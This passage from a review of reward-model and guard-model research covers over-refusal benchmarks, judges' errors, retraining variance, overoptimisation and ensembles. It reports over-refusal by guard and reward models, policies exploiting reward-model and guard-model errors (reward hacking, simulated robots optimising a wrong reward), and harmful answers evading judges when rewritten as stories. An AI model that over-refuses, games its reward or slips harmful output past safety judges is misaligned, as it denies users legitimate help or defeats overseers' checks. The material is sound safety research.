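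In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from the answer, and use its error as an extra signal in reward-model training. This addresses reward models' tendency to neglect the prompt, and it avoids listing either kind of feature. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for models built on Gemma 2. The decoder also picked shorter and less flattering answers 87.7% of the time, but preferring short answers is itself reliance on length unless the short answers are better.

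### Deciding which differences should matter

All these methods need someone to say which edits preserve the correct ranking. This is easy for quotation marks but harder when the edit concerns a person. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) cites evidence that reward models change their preferences when a statement such as "I am a woman" precedes otherwise identical responses. The paper adds that ignoring such facts is not always desirable, because some tasks require treating groups differently.

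If a user mentions that she is seventy before asking about a spreadsheet formula, her age shouldn't affect which of two answers is better. It should if she asks about a sleeping pill, because older people face a higher risk of falls and confusion from some of these drugs. If she asks whether to take up motorcycling, some people would want the answer to dwell on the danger and others would find that patronising. A tester who labels the mention of her age as a meaning-preserving edit to the motorcycling question is taking a side in that disagreement.

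## Tests on borderline harm

Harm is hard to draw a boundary around because the same words can appear in a harmless question and a dangerous one, and an answer that helps one person may help another do damage. Mistakes on such cases can make a system refuse too much or too little, so a test has to measure both errors.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

XSTest, a test suite by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains harmless requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones. For example, someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program. A system that relies on the word "kill" will treat this request like one about how to kill a neighbour, and if it refuses the harmless request, that is an over-refusal.

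A guard model over-refuses when it labels a harmless prompt harmful. A reward model can contribute to over-refusal by scoring a refusal above a good answer to a harmless request, because training then pushes the policy towards refusing.

A test needs both harmful and harmless requests, because a system that always prefers refusal gets every harmful one right. On XSTest, the small harmlessness-only models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* preferred refusals almost regardless of the request.

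Some well-known benchmarks cannot detect this fault. HarmBench, for instance, consists entirely of harmful requests, so a guard model that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, compares guard models on HarmBench and on two tests that also include harmless prompts:

| Guard model | HarmBench | OpenAI moderation | ToxicChat |
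|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 100.0 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 98.9 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 98.7 | 74.1 | 71.5 |
| LlamaGuard4 12B | 97.2 | 73.5 | 51.3 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.2 | 81.0 | 75.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 57.3 | 80.5 | 72.9 |

The four models that did best on HarmBench did worst on the moderation test. They may flag more readily, which carries no penalty when every request is harmful. Qwen3Guard scored higher on the same moderation prompts in loose mode, which supports this explanation.

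### Requests where two values conflict

Telling someone how to stop a Python process does no harm, so a judge has nothing to weigh against the benefit. But if a tenant who has locked herself out asks how to open her front door without a key, the answer would help her and would also help a burglar. Even a judge who fully understands her plainly worded request has to decide how much risk the help is worth.

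Such requests have a boundary of their own. Suppose that complying adds $\Delta_h$ units of helpfulness and $\Delta_s$ units of harm compared with refusing, and that the reward model gives these the weights $w_h$ and $w_s$. The margin in favour of complying is

$$m = w_h\,\Delta_h - w_s\,\Delta_s,$$

which is zero when $\Delta_s/\Delta_h = w_h/w_s$. The boundary therefore depends on the ratio of the two weights, and a reward model can learn a sensible weight for each value without learning a sensible ratio.

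For example, suppose the training pairs vary only one value at a time. When two answers differ by one unit of helpfulness, 73% of judges choose the more helpful one, and when they differ by one unit of harm, 98% choose the safer one. The best-fitting weights are $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ for helpfulness and $\ln(0.98/0.02) \approx 3.9$ for harm. The reward model will then score a refusal higher unless complying adds nearly four times as much helpfulness as harm. This ratio comes from the judges agreeing more about harm than about helpfulness, not from any judge weighing one against the other, and only pairs in which the two values conflict could correct it.

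### Rewarding more than refusal

A simple safety benchmark marks refusal as right and compliance as wrong, so a reward model can pass it by always preferring the refusal. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) grades answers more finely. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features of a good answer, then scored every answer from 1 to 5. The benchmark has over 18,000 preference pairs, covering 37 kinds of situation for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Most of the prompts come from real conversations, and 14 language models wrote the answers.

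These scores can rank two harmless answers against each other. Zhou and colleagues argue that a request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, but one about self-harm also calls for care. If a user writes that she wants to hurt herself, a kind reply that urges her to ring a crisis line could therefore score higher than a one-line refusal. A reward model that only detects refusals would have no good basis for ranking the two replies.

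Finer distinctions also make the labels less certain. Three annotators checked a sample and agreed with GPT-4's harmlessness labels 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the labels in RewardBench. GPT-4o was the most accurate model on harmlessness, ranking 81.4% of pairs correctly. It has the same developer as GPT-4, which supplied the labels, so some of its lead may be due to similarities in how the two models rank responses.

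Reward models that did well on helpfulness often did less well on harmlessness, and vice versa. Eurus-RM-7B ranked 81.8% of helpfulness pairs correctly but 69.3% of harmlessness pairs, while Starling-RM-34B ranked 77.4% and 79.5% correctly. Among the top ten models, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a trade-off.

The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than it appears from that number. A model that judges one value poorly must judge the other very well to reach the top ten overall, and this kind of selection tends to produce a negative correlation by itself. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between the published pairwise accuracies for helpfulness and harmlessness is about +0.69, so models that judged one better generally judged the other better too. For the top ten models on the leaderboard, the correlation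 is about +0.08.

There may still be a trade-off between the two values among strong models, for instance if a network encodes both in overlapping features. But each pair in *RMB* tests only one value, so the benchmark cannot show how a reward model would balance the two in the case of the locked-out tenant.

The models' accuracy varied more between situations on harmlessness than on helpfulness. In situations involving sex, some models ranked over 70% of pairs correctly and others did worse than guessing. All the models were weak on privacy and intellectual property. Some generative models gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety rules, so a low score may partly reflect those rules.

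A stricter version of the test requires the model to rank a good answer above every worse one in a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmlessness score fell from 76.4% on pairs to 51.8% on lists, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 66.1% to 29.9%. A policy in training can produce many answers to the same request, so these failures matter even when most pairwise comparisons are right.

### Judges of harm on unfamiliar answers

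Researchers often use a language model as a judge of whether another model's answer is harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an answer's style affected the verdicts of four such judges. The researchers took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A human annotator who hadn't seen the original labels agreed with them on at least 99% of the rewritten answers, so the rewriting had almost no effect on whether a person considered an answer harmful.

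The story format had the largest effect:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original → story | False alarms: original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

Three of the judges flagged fewer answers of both kinds, which suggests that the story format moved their verdicts towards "harmless" instead of making them random. Llama Guard 3's verdicts moved slightly the other way. Each answer counts for two percentage points, so WildGuard's rise in missed harm amounts to five answers and could be partly luck. Bulleted lists changed every judge's accuracy by at most two points, so a developer who tested only that format would have concluded that style hardly mattered.

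*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) made a larger comparison with human labels, using four language models' answers to 100 harmful requests in ordinary and adversarial tests. People rated 6,642 answers on a five-point scale from clear refusal to full compliance. The 1,437 answers rated as partial compliance or higher counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels, so disagreement between people is unlikely to explain most of the judges' errors.

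On a balanced set of 2,746 answers, the four judges did little better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answer. For answers to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them and 58% when Gemma-27B did. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, the same classifier was right on 83% of the original answers.

The choice of answers probably explains much of this difference. The human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that would have raised the average. The result in *A Coin Flip for Safety* applies to answers that one judge has already misclassified or that are hard to classify, and a judge that does poorly on them could still do well on a typical test set.

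Moving the cutoff wouldn't fix the errors. One judge, JailJudge, scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on how the researchers had elicited them. At 0.48, a randomly chosen harmful answer was slightly less likely than a randomly chosen harmless one to get the higher harm score.

Accuracy varied between categories of harm and between individual requests. The judges' average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges had handled best. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the requests using the same accuracy they then reported.

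Combining several judges didn't solve the problem either. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% when the other three were all wrong. Judges can therefore agree by making the same mistake, perhaps because they learned similar cues. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guard models often treat refusal wording as a sign that an answer is harmless.

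### Training on harmless neighbours

Contrast sets test a boundary with closely matched examples, and HaloGuard's developers used a similar idea in training. They wrote a "constitution" of natural-language rules and divided it into 2,940 narrow subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate requests and the harmless topics a classifier is likely to confuse with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the harmless topics include fire investigation and forensic science.

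A language model then wrote harmful prompts, along with harmless ones on the same topics that used much the same vocabulary. Each of these harmless prompts had one of nine legitimate purposes, such as legal, historical, clinical or journalistic work. Other harmless prompts used violent language figuratively, as in "kill it in the market", or covered everyday subjects. Of the 1.26 million prompts in the final dataset, 35% were harmful, 48% were harmless but near a boundary and 17% were ordinary harmless prompts.

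Even when harmful and harmless prompts share a topic, other cues could reveal the label. If every harmless prompt sounded scholarly, the classifier could learn that scholarly language is safe. The developers therefore added the same kinds of framing, including educational framing, to both sets of prompts. Earlier, they had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the resulting classifier labelled the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Translating the harmless prompts too reduced this problem.

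The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful and these rates applied, a service with 100,000 requests would correctly block about 90 and wrongly block about 4,300. Everyday requests are probably easier to classify than those in the benchmarks, but even with a much lower false-alarm rate, most blocked requests would be harmless.

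The larger, 4-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of about 92. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two conflicting pairs of error rates for it. In one, the model missed 7.7% of harmful prompts and had a false alarm rate of 4.7%. In the other, it missed 9.6% and had a false alarm rate of 3.5%. Because of this conflict, it is unclear whether the larger model mainly reduced missed harm or false alarms.

The developers reviewed 1,420 failures to find out how many came from bad labels. They decided that the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the cases where their model had apparently missed harm, such as a request for a joke about men. But they judged these cases by their own constitution, so the result mostly shows that the benchmark uses a different boundary. The false alarms are more informative, because the developers accepted that 97% of them were real mistakes. Over-refusal remained even though nearly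 half of the training data was harmless prompts near a boundary.

The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the test. PolyGuardPrompts, which has 17 languages, gave these results for the smaller model:

| Language group | False alarms | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
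| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

Even in English, the rate was five times the 4.3% found on the other benchmarks. The only Indic language in PolyGuardPrompts is Hindi and the only Southeast Asian one is Thai, so the two highest rates each seem to come from a single language. The developers attribute these rates to a small share of harmful training examples in the two groups. But their own figures put this share even lower for European languages and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where false alarms were much rarer.

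These results don't show how much the paired prompts helped, because *HaloGuard 1.0* includes no comparison with a model trained on the same amount of data without the pairs. The larger model's biggest gains over its rivals were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and the developers had used prompts from the training data of both as style examples. They used material from XSTest in the same way, so a good XSTest score would be weak evidence of how the model handles new harmless requests.

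### Training the policy to avoid doubtful answers

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, consider systems in which a guard model estimates the probability $t$ that an answer is unsafe, and the system replaces the answer with a refusal if $t$ is at least 0.5. If developers train the policy only to avoid being blocked, it may learn to give answers just below the cutoff, where the guard model is most likely to be wrong. Ball and Haupt instead trained the policy to give answers that the guard model could classify with confidence, and left the guard model unchanged.

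Their argument assumes that showing an answer becomes less valuable as $t$ rises, while blocking it becomes more valuable. If the cutoff is where the two are equally valuable, the best available action is worth least at the cutoff and at least as much on either side. They therefore reward distance from it:

$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) - 0.5|,$$

where $u$ is the score from an ordinary reward model. An answer with $t = 0.45$ gains 0.05 from the second term, one with $t = 0.02$ gains 0.48 and one with $t = 0.97$ gains 0.47. A clearly harmful answer thus earns nearly as much from this term as a clearly harmless one, because the guard model should block it.

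The second term can differ by at most 0.5 between two answers, so an answer that the reward model scores more than 0.5 higher will win regardless of the guard model's estimate. To isolate the guard model's effect, Ball and Haupt also trained policies on the second term alone. They used 7,880 harmful, harmless and adversarial prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate the whole system's output, including any refusals the guard model substituted. The table shows changes from the original policy. Helpfulness should rise and harmfulness should fall.

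| Policy | Both terms: helpfulness | Both terms: harmfulness | Guard term only: helpfulness | Guard term only: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.13 | −0.09 | −0.73 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.05 | −0.11 | +0.04 | −0.09 |

Harmfulness fell in every case, and the three larger policies stayed about as helpful as before. The guard term's advantage over ordinary training is less clear. Compared with policies that Ball and Haupt trained on the reward model alone, policies trained on the guard term alone did as well or better, but policies trained on both terms had mixed results.

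With the guard term alone, the smallest policy learned to refuse almost everything, which made it much less helpful. The formula doesn't prevent this, since a guard model can be very confident that a refusal is safe. The larger policies avoided this collapse, but their helpfulness on harmful requests fell by 0.11 to 0.18 points. This could mean they gave fewer of the answers that *RMB* favours, which decline the dangerous part of a request and still help the user.

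The method also depended on the guard model. When the smaller ShieldGemma-2B replaced Llama Guard 2, Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness fell by 0.89 points. A variant that encouraged clearly unsafe answers to prompts classified as unsafe made three of the four policies more harmful, partly because the guard model missed some of those answers.

Ball and Haupt warn that the method may fail if the guard model is confidently wrong about some type of harm, because training could then make the policy produce more of it. Their argument holds only if the chance of real harm rises, or at least does not fall, as the guard model's score rises. JailJudge's AUROC of 0.48 on one group of answers shows that a judge's scores can fail to meet this condition. If a guard model gave a harmful answer a $t$ of 0.02, that answer would receive almost the largest possible bonus and the system would show it to the user.

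## Retraining reward models and optimising against them

The most direct way to test whether a reward model's verdict is stable is to retrain the model with the same preference pairs, labels and settings, but a different random seed. The seed determines the final layer's starting weights and the order of the training pairs. If the retrained model reverses the original verdict on a test pair, the labels and the test pair can't be the cause, because neither has changed. Tests that switch datasets or reword answers don't isolate the cause as clearly.

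Retraining detects only errors that differ between runs. In the earlier example where alarming wording varied twice as much as harm, every run that started near zero reached the same wrong verdict. Even a small change in the margin can reverse a verdict, as in the earlier example of the father's request.

### Twenty-five versions of one reward model

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the random seed in both pre-training and fine-tuning. They pre-trained the language model T5 five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pre-training seed also affected which texts a copy was trained on, because no pre-training run covered the whole collection. Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries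 of Reddit posts and the other between helpful replies in Anthropic's data.

The 25 largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4% on held-out pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For helpful replies, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points. These small deviations show that the models got about the same number of pairs right, but not whether they made errors on the same pairs. Two models that are each right 71.4% of the time disagree on 41% of pairs if their errors are independent, and on none if they make the same errors.

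Eisenstein and colleagues measured agreement directly on new answers. A policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and they checked how often two reward models put the same one first. These are the results for the largest models:

| Answers to choose from | Summaries: same pre-training | Summaries: different pre-training | Replies: same pre-training | Replies: different pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
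| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% |

Changing only the fine-tuning seed reversed the ranking of 14% of summary pairs, and changing the pre-training seed as well reversed 22%. Larger models did not agree more across seeds. For the smallest models, the rates were 10% and 19%.

Much of the disagreement was about which of several good answers was best. The summary that a reward model scored highest out of 16 was 1.78 points above the average. Models with different pre-training scored the same summary 1.35 points above average, or 76% as much. If two models' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.76, the models should agree on 77.5% of pairs, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

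Under the same assumption, verdicts with small margins are the most likely to change. A model with different pre-training would reverse about 28% of the original model's verdicts when the margin is half the standard deviation of all its margins, but only 1% when the margin is twice the standard deviation. These percentages are calculated, not measured, and they depend on distance from the model's own boundary, not the concept's. Eisenstein and colleagues did not sort their pairs by how much people disagreed.

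To isolate the effect of shift, they sampled a policy's output every 2,000 steps while training it to write summaries, and had the same reward models rank each set of samples. The correlation between the models' rankings fell during training, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak and the reward models had different pre-training. This is probably because the answers became less familiar to the reward models, though the policy may also have come to write more uniform answers, which would be harder to rank consistently.

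### Ten scoring layers on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) later trained a set of reward models that had much more in common. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, they first trained one reward model, built on the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B-it, on a public mixture of preference datasets. They then froze the network, added nine new scoring layers beside the original one and trained all ten layers on the same data. They call the ten reward models "independently trained", but the models differ only in their final layers, which have 2,048 weights each.

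Banerjee and colleagues compared the ten scores for each preferred answer in four parts of RewardBench. The variance of these scores ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 in every part, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Adding a constant to all of a layer's scores could produce such a spread without changing any verdict, so they also calculated the variance of the margins, which was substantial too.

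They did not count reversed verdicts, and the variance alone doesn't determine how many there were. If a pair's margin has a standard deviation of 2 and an average of 6, almost every layer will score the same answer higher. If the average is 1, about 31% of layers will score the other answer higher. They also did not separate borderline pairs from typical ones, so their study, like the one by Eisenstein and colleagues, does not show whether the instability is concentrated at the boundary of a value.

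The design is close to the retraining test proposed earlier for the prototype account. That account predicts the same result from every random start, so the spread in results counts against it. But the training was brief. At the published learning rate and number of steps, each weight could move by only about 0.02, roughly the size of the random values such layers usually start from. Longer training might have removed some of the disagreement, while retraining the whole network would probably have added to it.

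### How optimisation moves answers away from the labels

A reward model's errors do more damage once a policy is trained to score highly. Suppose a policy can choose between 100 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A randomly chosen answer's score is right on average, but choosing the highest-scoring answer favours positive errors, so that answer is overrated by about 2.5 points on average. With 10,000 answers, it is overrated by about 3.9 points.

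Reward models also tend to make larger errors where they have no labels to correct them. The answers with the most inflated scores therefore probably differ from the training data, and optimising a policy for high scores will make it produce more of them.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed this in simulated robots. Each task had a formula for the true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of movements. They trained a reward network on the labels, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

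| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the poor policy than for the good one, so the robots had successfully optimised the wrong reward.

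The feeding task shows how a reward can be nearly perfect on test data and still fail. Let $d$ be the signed distance from the patient's mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The reward should rise as $|d|$ falls. In most training examples the spoon approached from the front, where $d$ and $|d|$ are equal, so a reward that rises as $d$ falls fits those examples just as well. Behind the mouth, the second reward keeps rising as the spoon moves further back. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and beyond. This is another case of underspecification, but here optimisation led the policy into the situations where the two rewards differ.

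Tien and colleagues then varied what the reward network could see and how reliable its labels were:

- **Distractor features.** The speed of the robot's joints was irrelevant to reaching the target, but it was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin at speeds that hardly occurred there. Performance improved almost steadily as the researchers removed irrelevant features. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the distance to the mouth, which the true reward also used.
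- **Label noise.** In one condition, the simulated judge chose the better movement only with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. In another, it skipped pairs in which both movements were bad. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse.
- **Missing information.** When the reward network could not see the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot that could not see the food either, but trained on the true reward, still succeeded 99.0% of the time.

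A reward model for a chatbot could lack information in the same way. If annotators look up an answer's sources but the model sees only the text, it has to predict their verdicts from whatever features of the text happen to correlate with accurate sourcing.

Tien and colleagues tried to discourage the policy from leaving the training data by training a second network to detect unfamiliar behaviour and adding its output as a penalty. Performance got worse because the policy could now exploit the second network's mistakes as well. Their robots had far simpler inputs than a language model, so the results are evidence for the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in chatbots.

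### Training a new agent on an old reward

In many reward-learning systems, the agent in training also supplies the examples that people compare. Even if the agent ends up behaving well, the learned reward may be accurate only for the situations that agent visited. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing the learned reward and using it to train a new agent from scratch.

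In an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues trained the original agent for between 1 million and 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agents ran better, but the new agents trained on the resulting rewards ran worse. A likely reason is that the long-trained agents supplied mostly examples of skilled running, so the labels gave little information about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. Longer training did not have this effect in the researchers' simpler environments.

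Another experiment rewarded agents for staying in the inner of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. The original agents spent most of their time there, so the labels hardly covered the outer room. Some reward networks scored places in the outer room above any in the inner room, and several new agents settled there and received almost none of the actual reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The high scores in the outer room were specific to individual networks, so averaging reduced them.

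Something similar could happen when a developer keeps a reward model and replaces the policy. If most of the comparisons came from a polished chatbot, the reward model has little basis for ranking the answers of an untrained one. This might also help explain why Malik and colleagues found that a reward model worked less well with a policy built on a different base model.

### Combining several reward models

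An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that $k$ models give to the same answer:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The first is the mean. The second is the minimum, which is high only if every model gives a high score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, weighted by $\lambda$.

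Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and three reward models score three answers. The last column uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Off topic | 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.20 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Long, neatly formatted and wrong | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | 3.00 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

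The first model badly overrates the off-topic answer, giving it a score of 5.0, which lifts its mean score above that of the correct answer. Using the minimum score or a variance penalty prevents this. But all three models overrate the wrong answer by about the same amount, so that answer wins under every rule.

The models' scores must also be comparable. The training loss permits one model to score every answer about kettles ten points lower than the others do, and the minimum would then be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

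Coste and colleagues treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores and used its preference labels to train ensembles of five smaller models, which differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With 44-million-parameter models, ensembles improved the true score of the chosen answers by up to about 30% over the average single model. The improvement rose to as much as about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With these noisy labels, choosing by the ensemble's mean score eventually led to worse answers as the number of answers grew, but choosing by its lowest score, or by the mean minus a penalty for variance, did not.

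Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Using the minimum of the five models' scores or penalising their variance prevented it only when combined with a small penalty on the policy's drift, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably limited how much the policy improved. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when a policy optimised their mean score, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. Optimising the mean therefore moved the policy towards answers on which the models disagreed.

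Banerjee and colleagues instead used disagreement to adjust the drift penalty. They multiplied the penalty by the variance of the ten scores, so that a policy could move freely towards answers on which the scoring layers agreed but not towards others. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with this method and 80 with an ordinary penalty. According to a larger reward model, 5% of the copies trained with the adjusted penalty ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29% of the others, while average quality was about the same.

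A cautious ensemble, like Armstrong's cautious way of combining candidate rules, can favour a refusal over a helpful answer to an unusual but harmless request. Reward models may agree more about refusals than about unusual answers, because refusals are often alike. Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues measured whether their ensembles increased over-refusal.

### Errors that every model shares

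Ensembles gave more modest protection when Eisenstein and colleagues tested them on human preferences. The table gives a larger reward model's scores for policies trained for helpfulness using the smallest reward models. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five models, and a lower drift penalty allowed more optimisation.

| Drift penalty | Single model | Ensemble, same pre-training | Ensemble, different pre-training |
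|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The ensemble was much more robust when its members had different pre-training, but optimising against it still produced a worse policy at the lowest penalty than at 0.05. Larger reward models were also more robust, but the still larger model used for scoring was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, detected more overoptimisation when it evaluated the policies trained with the largest reward models.

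The shared errors were visible in what the policies wrote. About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the helpfulness data contained lists. After training, the share rose to around half for policies trained against the ensemble and against three of its five members. The labels gave no obvious reason to favour lists, so the preference may come from something else the reward models had in common, such as similar pre-training text. Policies trained on summary preferences wrote summaries about twice as long and copied longer passages from the original posts. Those trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for factual errors.

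The earlier example with 100 equally good answers shows why adding more models doesn't solve this. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the overrating of the top answer from 2.5 points to 1.1. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all of them, averaging five models reduces the overrating only to 1.9, and adding more models can't reduce it below about 1.8. The theory behind Banerjee and colleagues' method doesn't account for this problem, because it assumes that each score equals the true reward plus random noise with an average of zero.

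Shared errors may also explain why Coste and colleagues had better results. They flipped labels at random, and different models may fit random mistakes differently. Human annotators often make systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers, and every model trained on their labels can learn the same bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near a decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. Disagreement between retrained models is therefore a useful warning when the request is of a familiar kind and the margin is small. When an answer is unfamiliar, the models may all extend the same pattern too far, so their agreement is much less reassuring.

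### Searching for a reward model's own mistakes

Developers can also look for overrated and underrated answers before a policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present a method called REFORM that uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search:

1. The developers select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential.
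2. They train one policy to write good answers and another, using reversed labels, to write bad ones. As the first policy writes, the reward model picks the lowest-scoring of its likely next tokens. As the second writes, it picks the highest-scoring. An extra term keeps the text fluent.
3. They keep each new good answer that scores below the original bad one, and each new bad answer that scores above the original good one.
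4. They add these answers to the training data with the correct labels and train the reward model again.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. They measured how much the reward models' accuracy fell when a language model added padding to test answers or repeated, misspelled or capitalised their harmful words. On average, accuracy fell less with REFORM than with ordinary training, although capitalisation was a partial exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, these drops amount to three and nine extra mistakes, which could be due to chance. Policies trained with the new reward models were about as good as before or slightly better.

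The search has an advantage over methods that edit length or formatting because it does not need a list of spurious cues in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang compared it with prompting a language model to vary chosen attributes of an answer. Prompting could find bad answers with inflated scores but had much less success finding good answers that scored too low. The latter are useful to find because scoring good answers too low can lead to over-refusal.

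REFORM cannot settle contested cases, because every new answer needs a label that is plainly correct. It also starts from the pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently, so it mainly finds misleading variants of typical cases. The labels depend on the two policies. If the policy meant to write good answers has learned from the same flawed preferences as the reward model, some of its answers will be bad, and REFORM will train the reward model to score them more highly. Pathmanathan and Huang used two language models to check samples of the generated answers, and suggest that people could label the answers before retraining.

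## What reward scores and internal representations show

Accuracy tests and retraining show where a reward model's verdicts are wrong or unstable, but not what its scores depend on. To find that out, researchers can label features of many answers and measure how the scores vary with them. They can also examine the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from text to score.

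### How scores vary with labelled features

Regression treats each score as a sum of contributions from labelled features:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if answer $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for pair $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features leave unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ estimates how many points a feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. Both answers in a pair share $\alpha_i$, so it cancels in the margin. Only pairs in which one answer has a feature and the other lacks it therefore help to estimate that feature's coefficient.

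*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two open 435-million-parameter reward models from OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant trained both on the same three general datasets, and the second also on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features. The target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values that developers wanted the model to learn. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a model may learn to reward by accident.

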